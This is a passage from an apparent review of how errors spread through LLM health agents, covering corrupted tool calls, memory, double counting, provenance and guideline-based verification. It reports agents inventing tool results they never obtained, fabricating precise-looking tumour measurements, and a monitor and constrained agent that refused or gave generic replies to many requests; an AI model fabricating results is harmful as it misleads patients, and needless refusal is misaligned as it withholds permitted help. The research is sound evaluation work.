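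Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula from earlier statistical work for how much dependent sources are worth. If k sources have errors that follow a bell curve, with the same variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. At ρ = 0.5, three modules are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of modules is worth more than two. The formula applies to numerical estimates, such as several measurements of heart rate, and gives only a rough guide for yes-or-no classifiers. But an agent's developers can seldom justify assuming that ρ is zero.

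Other errors disappear before they do any harm. The orchestrator may reject a wrong result, or the result may not matter to the user's question. Two errors can also cancel out, such as when a watch's readings and the personal baseline are always off by the same amount. If half of all errors disappeared in these ways, the five modules in the example would let an error through in about 12% of cases instead of 23%.

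The simple model can also overestimate accuracy, because a module that is right 95% of the time on good inputs may almost always be wrong on bad ones. A perfect risk calculator still gives the wrong risk if it receives another person's cholesterol. Multiplying the modules' separate accuracies cannot show how often this happens, so researchers have to put an error into a working agent and trace the error's effects.

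### One wrong value in the first tool call

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave agents the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a single wrong value inserted into the first tool call. The wrong value could be another patient's identifier, a related drug, a different city or a date shifted by 180 days. Its format was valid, so the tool accepted it and returned a normal-looking result for the wrong patient, drug, city or date.

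Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the wrong value raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. This average understates the damage when the altered call runs, because many agents never ran a valid call. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed a format check, the error rate rose from 26% to 71%. With the wrong value, agents failed two-thirds of the tasks in this group that they had solved without it. This comparison is less rigorous because Gurram could select these pairs only after seeing how the altered runs went.

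Agents seldom recovered. In 286 pairs, the answer changed from right to wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. In another 47 pairs, the answer was right only in the altered run. Ordinary variation, rather than errors cancelling out, probably explains many of these 47, since even two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini got different labels about 15% of the time. It must also explain some of the 286. The net increase of 22 points allows for variation in both directions.

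Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of about 95% with or without the wrong value. It ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was seldom a call to corrupt. In about half of the runs, it invented a result instead. Across 13 models, the share of runs in which an agent reported a tool result it had not obtained ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule used to count invented results missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

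Most of these inventions occurred because the test software let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one message, then ended the run before the tool could start. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the models in general, but they show that a badly designed connection between an orchestrator and its modules can lead to a blood-pressure reading that no device took. HiMe's check of each number against its database query should catch this kind of error, but it would not catch a correct number from the wrong patient's record.

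Developers often use language models to grade an agent's answers. When a panel of three models graded the same 1,085 pairs, the measured effect of the wrong value was only 2.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. For DeepSeek-V3, the panel's grades were slightly better with the wrong value, although the true error rate had risen by 33 points.

The judges had little chance of doing well because they compared each answer with a stored description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", that did not include the correct temperature. An answer with a plausible temperature from another city's data could therefore pass. Human graders had the same difficulty. In 18 cases, the majority verdict of three graders differed from that of a program that checked the tool calls and the data returned. The data supported the program in 16 of these cases and the graders in none. A judge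 that could see the calls and results might do much better, but a test in which a judge reads only the final advice could easily lead developers to conclude that errors do not spread through their agent. Gurram had used judges of this kind in earlier versions of the study and later withdrew several of its claims.

The size of the effect may be very different in a current health agent. The tools were simulated, the patients were invented, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The software also hid the format that each tool required, and showing it to GPT-4o-mini raised its accuracy without inserted errors from 28% to 55%. Newer models would almost certainly make fewer errors of their own, but the experiments on over-reliance described earlier suggest that they may still miss a plausible result for the wrong date.

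One kind of error can also lead to another. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) took failed runs of general-purpose agents, repaired one error, and let the agent continue with the same tool outputs to see whether a later error disappeared. They mapped which errors tend to follow others and used the map to help language models diagnose failures. On one benchmark, the map raised an open OpenAI model's score for naming the types of error in a run from 26 to 37 out of 100. That score is still low, so a developer investigating a bad recommendation should not expect a language model to find every fault behind it.

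### How an error becomes harder to detect

An error can change form and become harder to check as it moves through an agent. Suppose a module reports a resting heart rate of 72 beats per minute when the true value is 62. A second module calculates a 16% rise since last month, and the orchestrator then writes that the user's fitness has declined over the autumn. Anyone with database access can check the 72, but the statement about fitness doesn't include a number to look up.

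Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied how errors spread through a system of four language-model agents that wrote financial reports. The researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer turned these into a narrative, and the reviewer checked the narrative for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first stage, most of them by 15% to 40%, and tested two ways of detecting the errors at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

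| Stage | Form of the error | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by comparing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Extracted figure | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | Basis of a calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | Part of a narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | Part of an approved report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst and the writer reworked the figures. Little changed at the reviewer's stage, because the reviewer could check only whether the report was internally consistent, and a consistent report can still contain a false number. By the end, both methods missed 24% of the errors.

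Some errors also disappeared by themselves. In a separate run of the system without any checks, about 39% of the altered figures did not reach the final report. This can happen when a writer leaves out a false number without noticing that it is false.

Singh and Pawar chose finance because filings contain exact figures to compare with. They expect medical summaries to have the same problem but did not test any, so their percentages should not be applied to health agents. Heart rates and laboratory values resemble the figures in filings, because a database holds the original number. A finding in a photo has no such number, so the comparison that worked best in their test would not be possible.

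### Measurements that look more precise than they are

Medical images pose a further problem because an agent can turn a vague visual impression into an exact number. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) describes tests in which language models operated the software that specialists use to view scans. In one task, the agent compared two brain scans of the same patient and classified the tumour's response to treatment into one of four categories.

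In one case, the agent placed the same on-screen rectangle over a slice of each scan, although the slices came from different positions in the brain. A tool converted the centre of each rectangle into millimetre coordinates. The agent then reported that the tumour had measured 13.5 by 12.3 mm on the earlier scan and 18.3 by 19.9 mm on the later one. It multiplied these diameters to get 166 and 364 mm², calculated an increase of about 119%, and concluded that the disease had progressed. But the patient had a partial response, meaning the treatment was working.

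The arithmetic was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. But the agent had not traced the tumour's edges, aligned the two scans or used a measuring tool, so its diameters had no valid source. Each later step made them look more reliable. A doctor who read only "a 119% increase" would probably assume that someone had measured the tumour.

In another case, an agent tried to align two contrast-enhanced scans, but the software applied the alignment made for another type of scan. In its explanation, the agent still cited the aligned contrast scans, although the screen showed something else. In a lung case, a segmentation tool first marked an area close to the real tumour. The agent discarded this result, selected a wrong point by hand and had the tool mark the area around it. The agent then used the new outline as evidence for its answer. This resembles the earlier X-ray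 case of the collapsed lung, except that here the agent also replaced a nearly correct result.

These examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common each kind is. But the benchmark's scores show that unsupported answers are common. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right response category in 37% of the brain comparisons, the best result among the general-purpose models that used the viewing software, but it gave both the right category and correct supporting findings in only 8%. No model exceeded 18% on this stricter measure. Agents were also inconsistent. One completed all the required steps in only three of ten runs of the same alignment task.

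Home agents rarely handle MRI scans like these, which came from hospital patients, but a phone camera can cause the same mistake. If a user photographs a mole from 25 cm in March and from 20 cm in June, it will look 25% wider and 56% larger in area in the second photo even if it has not changed. An orchestrator that compares the two outlines could report "56% growth in three months", which would frighten most people and might send them for a biopsy. Each photo needs a ruler or another object of known size beside the mole for the comparison to be valid.

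### From an inference to a fact in the profile

The effects of the errors described so far could be limited to one conversation. But an agent that keeps a patient profile can save these errors to it, and a saved error can affect the agent's advice for months.

Suppose a skin classifier flags a mole, and the orchestrator saves "suspicious mole, possible melanoma" without the photo or the classifier's score. Two months later, the user asks about tiredness and weight loss. The orchestrator finds the entry, suggests that the symptoms could be related to melanoma, and saves a summary that mentions "a history of possible melanoma". The next time it shortens the profile, it may drop the word "possible". Each step changes little, but the profile would then list a history of cancer that no doctor diagnosed. If the agent uses the profile to fill in a form for an insurer or a new doctor, it passes the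 error on to them.

Little would prompt the later modules to check the entry. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes a way to trace such errors. Researchers plant a known error at one stage of an agent's memory and track everything derived from it. They repeat each test with a harmless edit that only reorders sentences, to separate the error's effect from ordinary variation. They found that a wrong record can still look like valid evidence when the agent uses it to answer. A health developer could use the same method by adding a false allergy to a test profile and recording which advice changes.

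An agent may follow a false memory even when it has identified the correct answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which an agent's memory wrongly linked Tuesdays with doubling a number. The agent identified 61 as the correct answer to a new problem, but doubled it and answered 122. This is one illustrative case, and a false medical entry would usually be harder to recognise than an arithmetic error.

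Agents also mistake their own suggestions for things the user has agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside medicine. In its scenarios, an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches, and the user either accepted or ignored it. When a pitch arrived weeks later, the agent should have declined it if the user had accepted the arrangement, and asked the user otherwise. Across four language models and several kinds of memory, no combination got both cases right more than 23% of the time. Giving agents fuller records of the proposals often made this confusion worse. With fuller records, the share of ignored proposals that one Qwen agent carried out rose from 26% to 53%. A health agent that once suggested skipping a medicine before exercise could later treat that suggestion as the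 user's plan.

These failures could affect many people. Ant Group's health agent, Ant Afu, already serves tens of millions of active users, according to *MedMemoryBench* (2026). Researchers have begun to build tests for such agents. *MedMemoryBench* uses year-long simulated medical histories that include distracting information. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether an agent corrects misreported values and recognises when an old value no longer applies. Both benchmarks use simulated users, who may correct mistakes more clearly than real people do.

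### Counting one result several times

An accurately recorded result can also mislead an agent. In the earlier example, a positive result from the skin classifier multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 (the likelihood ratio), which raises a user's probability from 1% to 8.3%.

Now suppose that the agent saves the positive result in the profile. At the next conversation, the orchestrator sees the classifier's score for the photo and also reads the profile entry. If it treats them as two separate findings, it multiplies the odds by 9 twice:

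odds = (1:99) × 9 × 9 = 81:99, a probability of 45%

If a monthly summary repeats the entry and the orchestrator counts that too, the odds become 729:99, or 88%. The correct probability is still 8.3%, because the only evidence is one photo of one mole. The agent may then tell the user that they almost certainly have cancer, when it should have asked for a better photo.

Language models do not usually multiply odds in this way, so the example shows how serious the mistake can be, not what a particular agent would answer. A model can make the same mistake without calculating odds, as when it writes "several findings in your record suggest melanoma".

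A new photo of the same mole is a harder case, because it adds some information but less than an independent test would. Suppose the classifier sees second photos of moles it has already flagged, and again flags 95% of the cancers and 50% of the harmless moles. The rate for harmless moles is high because whatever misled the classifier the first time is usually still there. The second positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9, which raises the probability of cancer from 8.3% to 15%. Counting the photo as an independent test would raise it to 45%. Developers can find the right likelihood ratio only by testing the classifier on repeated photos of the same moles.

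Telling a model to count each source once does not solve this. Shao and colleagues gave four recent models 2,976 small puzzles in which two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompts stated how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, so the exact probability was known. Counting each source once gave the right answer when a source's three reports were copies of one another, but it discarded two-thirds of the reports when their errors were independent.

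Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles with independent errors, but their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. A test that checked only whether models followed the instruction would therefore have given the two strongest models full marks and missed their loss of accuracy.

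The puzzles specified how dependent the reports were, which a health agent would rarely know. But if the profile records the source of each entry, the agent can often tell whether two entries come from the same photo. Ordinary code could then remove exact repeats and leave only new measurements for the orchestrator to weigh.

### Stored insights in intensive care

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent stores its own theories about a patient. The study used records from 94 intensive-care stays. After reading each patient's whole record, senior doctors judged which actions would have helped and which could have done harm in each of 930 half-hour periods. The agent saw only what had happened up to that point.

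The ICU-Evo agent keeps five kinds of memory: recent readings, trends, critical events, summaries of the stay and "insights". Every six hours, a language model proposes explanations for the patient's condition, such as an unusual response to a drug. It collects evidence for and against each explanation from the log of critical events and saves the explanation as an insight if the evidence for it is stronger. A language model also writes that log, so a mistake in the log could produce a false insight and then count as evidence for that insight.

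The table shows what happened when Shen and colleagues removed the insights. The recommendation score is the share of periods in which at least one of the agent's five recommendations matched an action the doctors supported. The harmful rate is the share of recommendations that matched an action the doctors warned against.

| Model | Memory | Recommendation score | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
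| Qwen3-235B | Complete | 0.526 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-235B | Without insights | 0.601 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Complete | 0.676 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Without insights | 0.555 | 0.088 |

Qwen scored higher without insights, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the insights misled it. They call this anchoring, meaning that the agent commits to an early explanation and ignores later evidence. The agent kept about six such explanations per patient, and 80% of them predicted that the patient would differ from the average, for example by tolerating a treatment poorly.

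The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the change from 0.526 to 0.601 suggests. Removing the trends, the critical events or the summaries also raised Qwen's score, to between 0.557 and 0.595, so Qwen may have been given too much text. Removing the insights also made its recommendations slightly more harmful, which is hard to explain if the insights were mostly false. For Gemini, removing the insights lowered the score but also cut the rate of harmful recommendations from 30% to 9%. Removing any other part of Gemini's memory had nearly the same effect. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

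A fuller memory led some agents to act more readily, but not more safely. With GPT-5.4, the complete memory raised the recommendation score from 0.480 to 0.676 compared with a system that only looked up similar earlier periods, but the harmful rate roughly doubled, from 23% to 47%. Shen and colleagues found that agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and recommend the whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons against it. Intensive-care patients are far sicker than most people who wear a watch, and a home agent cannot give drugs. But it could still recommend the usual next step for a disease that is only a hypothesis in the user's profile.

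### Checking values before other modules use them

It is best to stop an error before another module builds on it. Singh and Pawar compared three versions of their financial system. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report. A check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, but checks after each of the first three agents reduced it to 16.2%. The check after the first agent detected 75.4% of the errors, and the one after the third detected 10.7%.

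This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks. No agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged, so it could hardly reduce the number that survived. In the detection test, comparing numbers found 67% of the errors in the finished report. A health agent that held back any message that failed its final check would therefore do much better than 58.4%, but it could not undo an entry that an earlier step had saved. Singh and Pawar recommend a check before anything enters an agent's permanent memory, although they did not test a system with one.

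Adding more checks of the same kind helped little. If the three checks had failed independently, together they would have caught 89% of the errors. They caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone, because an error that passed the first comparison usually passed the later ones too. A different kind of check would probably help more.

For a health agent, useful early checks could include these:

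- Does the patient identifier or date in a tool call match the user's request? Gurram suggests comparing the two, since a format check cannot detect a valid value for the wrong person.
- Does a number match the original reading in the database?
- Does a measurement from an image come with a known scale and an outline of what the agent measured?

Developers also have to decide what happens after a check catches an error. In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's checks caught, the false number disappeared but the correct one did not replace it. Such a gap is more serious in a health summary than in a financial report, because a missing high glucose reading could make the user look healthy. The agent should therefore state that a value is missing.

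Not every automatic check works. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped the agent after repeated tool errors or when an answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The monitor reduced wrong answers mainly by refusing a large share of questions, and it chose which ones to refuse no better than chance. It also missed the wrong values inserted into tool calls, because those calls ran normally. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes checking a new fact for self-consistency before an agent saves it. This could remove random mistakes, but a mistake the model makes every time would pass.

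### Passing uncertainty forward

A correct value can still cause an error if the next module doesn't know how uncertain it is. In the smartwatch study described earlier, only five of the 15 people who received an alert for atrial fibrillation had it on the ECG patch. Suppose an agent saves such an alert as "atrial fibrillation" and sends it to a module that estimates the risk of stroke. If the yearly risk is 4% for people with the condition and 1% for people without it, the module will report 4%. The correct estimate for someone with a one-in-three chance of having the condition is

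(1/3 × 4%) + (2/3 × 1%) = 2%

The difference could decide whether the agent tells the user to ask about blood thinners, which prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Here the risk module works correctly, and the error comes from leaving out the "one in three".

Good calibration in every module does not guarantee a calibrated final answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains for agents that act in several steps. If two well-calibrated modules each report 90% confidence, both are right in 81% of cases if their errors are independent, 90% if they always fail together, and 80% if they never do. Developers cannot tell which case applies from the separate confidence figures, so they need to measure how often the final advice is right at each level of stated confidence.

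Describing the uncertainty to the next module in words may not be enough, since models in the earlier search experiments mostly ignored labels that described a source as unreliable. Code that carries the probability from module to module, as in the stroke calculation, works even if the orchestrator ignores a written warning, but the first probability still has to be right. An uncalibrated score of 0.62 is still uncalibrated after passing through four modules, and the extra calculations may make it look more trustworthy to the user.

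### Keeping observations apart from inferences

Three recent memory designs try to stop agents from treating stored inferences as facts. *Eywa* (2026) keeps the original evidence unchanged and stores a language model's conclusions separately, so the agent can revise them. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) gives each item a time, a pointer to its evidence and a label for its origin, with one label reserved for inferences. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) separates whether a claim is in memory from whether evidence supports it. None of these designs is specific to health.

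In a health profile, the observation might be a photo of the left shoulder from 3 March, with the classifier's version and score. A separate entry would record the inference, an 8% chance of melanoma based on that photo and not confirmed by a clinician. If a monthly summary mentions the mole, it would link to the same photo. A program can then detect that the score, the inference and the summary all have one source, and avoid the jump from 8% to 88%. *LifeLong Digital Twin*, described earlier, similarly keeps predicted diseases out of the record of actual events.

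Labels help only if the orchestrator uses them. When Chen and colleagues added a note on whether the user had accepted each proposal, the share of paired cases that agents got right rose from 9% to 34% for Qwen and from 7% to 41% for DeepSeek, but stayed near zero for Gemini. A similar label in a health profile would record whether a clinician had confirmed a finding. Because even the best agent got fewer than half of the paired cases right, a program should enforce the most important rules, for example by refusing to pass an unconfirmed diagnosis to a module that expects a confirmed one.

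A profile also needs a way to withdraw conclusions when their evidence changes. Deleting "possible melanoma" after a dermatologist finds a harmless mole would leave behind any advice or later inference that relied on it. *PACMI* (2026) proposes storing the links between conclusions and their evidence as a graph. When new evidence replaces a memory, the system marks the memory as superseded and the claims that relied on it as needing verification. It keeps decisions based on those claims as history but no longer treats them as current. Replacing the melanoma entry would then also flag the old suspicion about the user's weight loss for review. This works only for links that the agent recorded when it made the inference. If the entry about the mole influenced the orchestrator's advice but the orchestrator didn't cite it, the graph has no link between them.

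## Tracing a recommendation back to data and evidence

Links between conclusions and their evidence matter for an agent's advice as well as for the patient profile. They are part of provenance, a record of where a value or claim came from and what happened to it on the way. A traceable health recommendation needs four links:

- to the readings it used, including the device, the time and any values that software filled in
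- to the computations, including the version of every program and model that ran
- to the medical evidence, including the passage and the edition
- to the rule or judgement that joined the readings to the evidence for this person

The references listed under an answer cover only the medical evidence, not the user's sensor data. If a loose watch strap distorted the reading, the agent may apply a sound guideline to an incorrect heart rate.

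### One alert, written out

Suppose an agent alerts a woman on 14 November that her overnight heart rate has been about 9 beats per minute above its usual level for three nights. The message adds that infections often cause this, and that she should call a doctor if she has chest pain or trouble breathing. A full trace might look like this:

| Link | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| Readings | 69, 70 and 71 beats per minute on the nights ending 12, 13 and 14 November; same watch and firmware as in October; no filled values |
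| Computations | Baseline of 61, the median of the 28 nights ending 11 November; standard deviation of 3; gaps of 8, 9 and 10 beats; version of the baseline program |
| Medical evidence | The field study by Alavi and colleagues for the link to infection; a named guideline and edition for the emergency symptoms |
| Rule or judgement | Alert after three nights in a row more than 6 beats above baseline, a threshold the developers chose; name and version of the language model that wrote the message |

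Writing the alert out like this exposes its weak point, the threshold. No guideline sets a threshold of 6 beats above a personal baseline, and 71 is well within the usual adult range of 60 to 100. The study by Alavi and colleagues supports "infections often cause this", but it also found many red alerts with other causes, so it would not support "you have an infection". Citing one heart guideline for the whole message would hide which parts rest on the developers' own judgement.

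The agent has to save these links while it works, because a language model's later account of which readings mattered would only be a guess. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (Yang, 2026) describes one way to do this. An orchestrator splits a question into retrieval, analysis and advice tasks, and lists the earlier results that each analysis or advice task may use. The advice module receives only those results and the user's profile, so the list limits which readings could have influenced its advice. On 1,500 questions about simulated users, the retrieval module was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for a model that received the whole record, so the structure did not reduce retrieval accuracy. But only an instruction keeps the language model that writes the final reply from adding unsupported claims. Yang also did not test the task lists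 separately from the rest of the design.

### Records that keep every change

Many databases replace an old value with a new one. An event-sourced record adds a dated entry for each change, names its source, and never alters earlier entries. The current profile is the result of applying all the entries in order:

profile_n = f(profile_(n−1), entry_n)

Here f is the program that updates the profile. For the heart-rate alert, part of the log could read:

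| Entry | Date | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 November | Heart rate 69 | Watch |
| 2 | 13 November | Heart rate 70 | Watch |
| 3 | 14 November | Heart rate 71 | Watch |
| 4 | 14 November | Three nights above baseline | Alert rule, from entries 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 14 November | Possible infection | Language model, from entry 4 |
| 6 | 14 November | Alert sent | Entries 4 and 5 |
| 7 | 20 November | Entry 2 withdrawn because her husband wore the watch that night | User |

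Entry 2 stays in the log after entry 7 is added. A program follows the links forward from entry 2 and finds entries 4, 5 and 6. When it runs the alert rule again without the husband's reading, it no longer finds three high nights in a row, which were the only evidence for "possible infection". The agent can then remove "possible infection" from the current profile and tell the woman that the alert was a mistake. It also has to recalculate every later baseline that included the reading. The alert stays in the log because she did receive it, and a doctor may want to know why she stopped exercising that week.

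Rerunning a step reproduces its output if the step follows fixed rules, but a language model may write something different each time. The system should therefore log the model's version, exact input and output, and flag the output for review when one of its sources fails.

Abbasian and colleagues point out that their proposed health agent, the Personal Care Utility, changes as it learns about a person, so its current state may no longer reproduce the advice it gave months ago. They suggest saving a snapshot of the personal model with each decision, plus a log of the inputs, the suspected cause and the chosen action. Developers could rebuild the old state from a complete event log without snapshots, but only if they also kept the old versions of their programs.

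Chen and colleagues describe their Autonomous Agent-orchestrated Digital Twin (AADT) as event-sourced, meaning that it records each update as an unalterable, timestamped entry. Their case study of a rare genetic disease comes close to a full trace. The patient's file contains a variant of uncertain significance in a gene linked to an inherited eye disease. The system checks the ClinVar database monthly and logs the result even when nothing has changed. In the eighth month, ClinVar lists the variant as likely pathogenic after new laboratory data and matching reports from several laboratories. The alert gives the new classification and its review status, and a fixed rule requires at least two of ClinVar's stars for review quality. A clinician can check each part without using a language model.

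The Angelman syndrome case shows why the dates and original wording matter. At 18 months, the boy's caregiver reported "seizure-like episodes". The record gave these the same standard code as the seizures doctors confirmed at age two. The script that extracts symptoms can recognise "no history of seizures" as a negative, but here it turned an uncertain observation into a definite one. If the episodes had been something else, a reviewer would have needed the caregiver's words to trace the false entry.

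The prototype is less strict than the design. The software overwrites a component's old file at each change, so undoing a change depends on what the separate logs retain. Chen and colleagues do not show how a false entry would be withdrawn. Their monthly scan looks only for upgrades of uncertain variants. It would not raise an alert if ClinVar downgraded a variant that had already led to a diagnosis, even though someone should then review the conclusions based on that variant.

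Keeping data so that a recommendation can be traced can also conflict with privacy. The skincare agent by Shahriar and colleagues does not store users' photos, which is sensible for pictures of faces. But a reviewer who sees that the classifier reported acne then can't check the photo it classified. A medical agent would have to keep the photo, perhaps on the user's own phone, for anyone to check the classifier's result.

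### Fixed rules that decide and a model that writes

Advice is easiest to trace when a rule made the decision. In the Personal Care Utility, fixed thresholds turn readings into events such as "high glucose after a meal". An orchestrator, which combines rules with other methods, chooses whether to send a safety alert, answer a question, make a gentle suggestion or stay silent. A language model then writes the message from the approved content. Abbasian and colleagues argue that it is hard to reconstruct how the evidence led to the advice when one model does the clinical reasoning and the writing in a single step.

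In one example, a person with type 2 diabetes asks why their glucose is high after lunch. The reply gives the current value, 212 mg/dL and rising, and mentions a 62-gram lunch at 12:05. It recommends a walk of 10 to 15 minutes because walking has lowered this person's spikes by about 30% on average. Each statement comes from a different component, so a user who actually ate lunch at 1 p.m. would know which record to correct. If the glucose were 54 mg/dL and falling, the system would instead send fixed emergency text, whatever the user's preferences.

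The model's wording can still change the meaning of a recommendation. According to Abbasian and colleagues, the module that looks for causes identified sitting as the most plausible *modifiable* contributor, meaning the one the person could do something about. The message makes a stronger claim by calling sitting "the most likely reason" for the rise, even though lunch is an obvious cause. Separating the decision from the wording prevents the model from choosing the treatment, but the system also needs to check that the message keeps the meaning the rule approved. Nobody has measured how often the wording would change that meaning.

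Shahriar and colleagues tested SkinAgent AI, a constrained design in which fixed code checks permissions, blocks diagnostic language and compares product claims with a database. However, its language model also plans the steps and selects tools. The researchers gave 60 requests to both the full system and a lighter version with few such checks. The lighter version completed 50 and the full system 17, but on the 16 requests that needed a tool, the full system succeeded 14 times and the lighter one 6 times.

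The full system gave the same generic reply to 39 of the 60 requests, which explains much of its poor score. Generic replies may also help explain why the system had no recorded safety violations in the larger test of 240 requests, since such a reply is unlikely to break a rule. A developer who adds strict checks should therefore measure how often the agent still gives a useful answer.

The evidence for SkinAgent's product advice was also incomplete. All 26 products it recommended were in the database, so a check that each product exists would have passed every recommendation. However, the ingredients matched the record for only 14 products, and the ratings also matched for only 14. The database had no information about stock. Shahriar and colleagues also did not keep the name or version of the language model used in the final tests, so no one can rerun those tests exactly from their detailed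 logs.

### A model that decides and guidelines that check it

Writing a rule for every possible diagnosis is impractical, so some developers let the model decide and then check its decision. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents a checking method called GLEAN. It estimates the probability that an agent's diagnosis is correct by comparing each step with clinical guidelines.

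The agent first works through a case, for example by taking a history, examining the patient, and ordering blood tests and a scan. GLEAN then retrieves guidelines for the diagnosis the agent reached. A second call to the language model judges whether each step agrees with a guideline. Its score, s, is the probability it gives to "yes" as opposed to "no". GLEAN combines the scores from T steps as

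S = Σ 0.5^(T−i) × ln(s_i / (1 − s_i))

where i is the number of the step. Agreement adds to S and disagreement subtracts from it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, their contributions are 0.55, −0.42 and 1.39, which add up to about 1.5. With three guidelines, GLEAN uses both the average and the lowest score for each step.

A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 cases with known answers, converts S into a probability. If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN adds another guideline and two for competing diagnoses. Steps that fit a competing diagnosis just as well then count for less, because findings such as fever and abdominal pain agree with the guidelines for many diseases.

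Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on hospital records of patients with one of three abdominal diseases. The table gives results for the larger of two Qwen models as the area under the curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a method ranks a correct diagnosis above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Disease | Agreement among 16 attempts | Model asked directly, with a guideline | GLEAN with extra checks |
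|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.913 | 0.858 | 0.986 |
| Cholecystitis | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.958 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.906 |

By design, half of the diagnoses in the test were wrong. Among the half that GLEAN rated most likely to be correct, 11% were wrong. Choosing the answer that GLEAN rated highest out of 16 attempts also raised the agent's accuracy from 59% to 78%, while choosing the most common answer raised it to 70%. Much of the benefit came from the content of the guidelines. With the smaller model and one guideline per case, the AUROC was 0.63 with an empty guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the full text.

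Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases rated GLEAN's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. They saw its scores while looking for errors, and the study did not compare this with reviewing cases without the scores, so it does not show that GLEAN helped them find more errors.

A more basic limitation for a home agent is that GLEAN tests whether the steps fit the guidelines but assumes the readings are correct. A heart rate from the wrong person could still fit a guideline. The formula also gives less weight to early steps, so in a four-step case the first step counts an eighth as much as the last. This makes sense in a hospital, where later tests usually provide more information about the disease, but many errors in a monitoring agent begin with the first reading. GLEAN's probabilities would also need to be recalibrated for healthy users, because every patient in the test had one of the three diseases.

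Fixed rules are better for catching a dangerously low glucose reading, where the threshold is known and a response is urgent. A check like GLEAN suits open-ended questions, but it provides a different kind of provenance. A reviewer can use it to see which step fitted the guidelines badly, but not why the model chose the diagnosis.

### Whether cited sources support the claims

A user who wants to check the medical evidence usually has only the citations. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the questions of whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation.

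A paper cited by a language model may not even exist. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked citations on orthopaedic topics against PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and found that only 49% had every bibliographic detail correct. The study calls this an upper bound on reliability because it did not test whether the papers supported the claims. But it also counted a small typing error the same as an invented paper, and a citation with a typing error can still be useful, so the figure could overstate or understate reliability.

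Studies that checked whether sources support a model's statements also found large gaps. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of seven models in which the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. GPT-4o is now old, but two studies from autumn 2026 show that the problem persists.

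In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September and checked the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. An automatic checker found support for 47% of the cited statements it could assess. It was stricter than human reviewers, and correcting for this gave an estimate of 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

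About 18% of overviews on high-risk questions, where users most need citations, had none, compared with 6% on low-risk questions. The difference was much smaller for short questions, so the length of the high-risk questions may explain part of it.

**Exact quotations.** In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter form of citation, which requires an exact quotation for every claim. They gave 14 models 222 artificial questions and passages from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The table shows five of the models. For the last column, another model searched the same passages for support that the answer had failed to quote.

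| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
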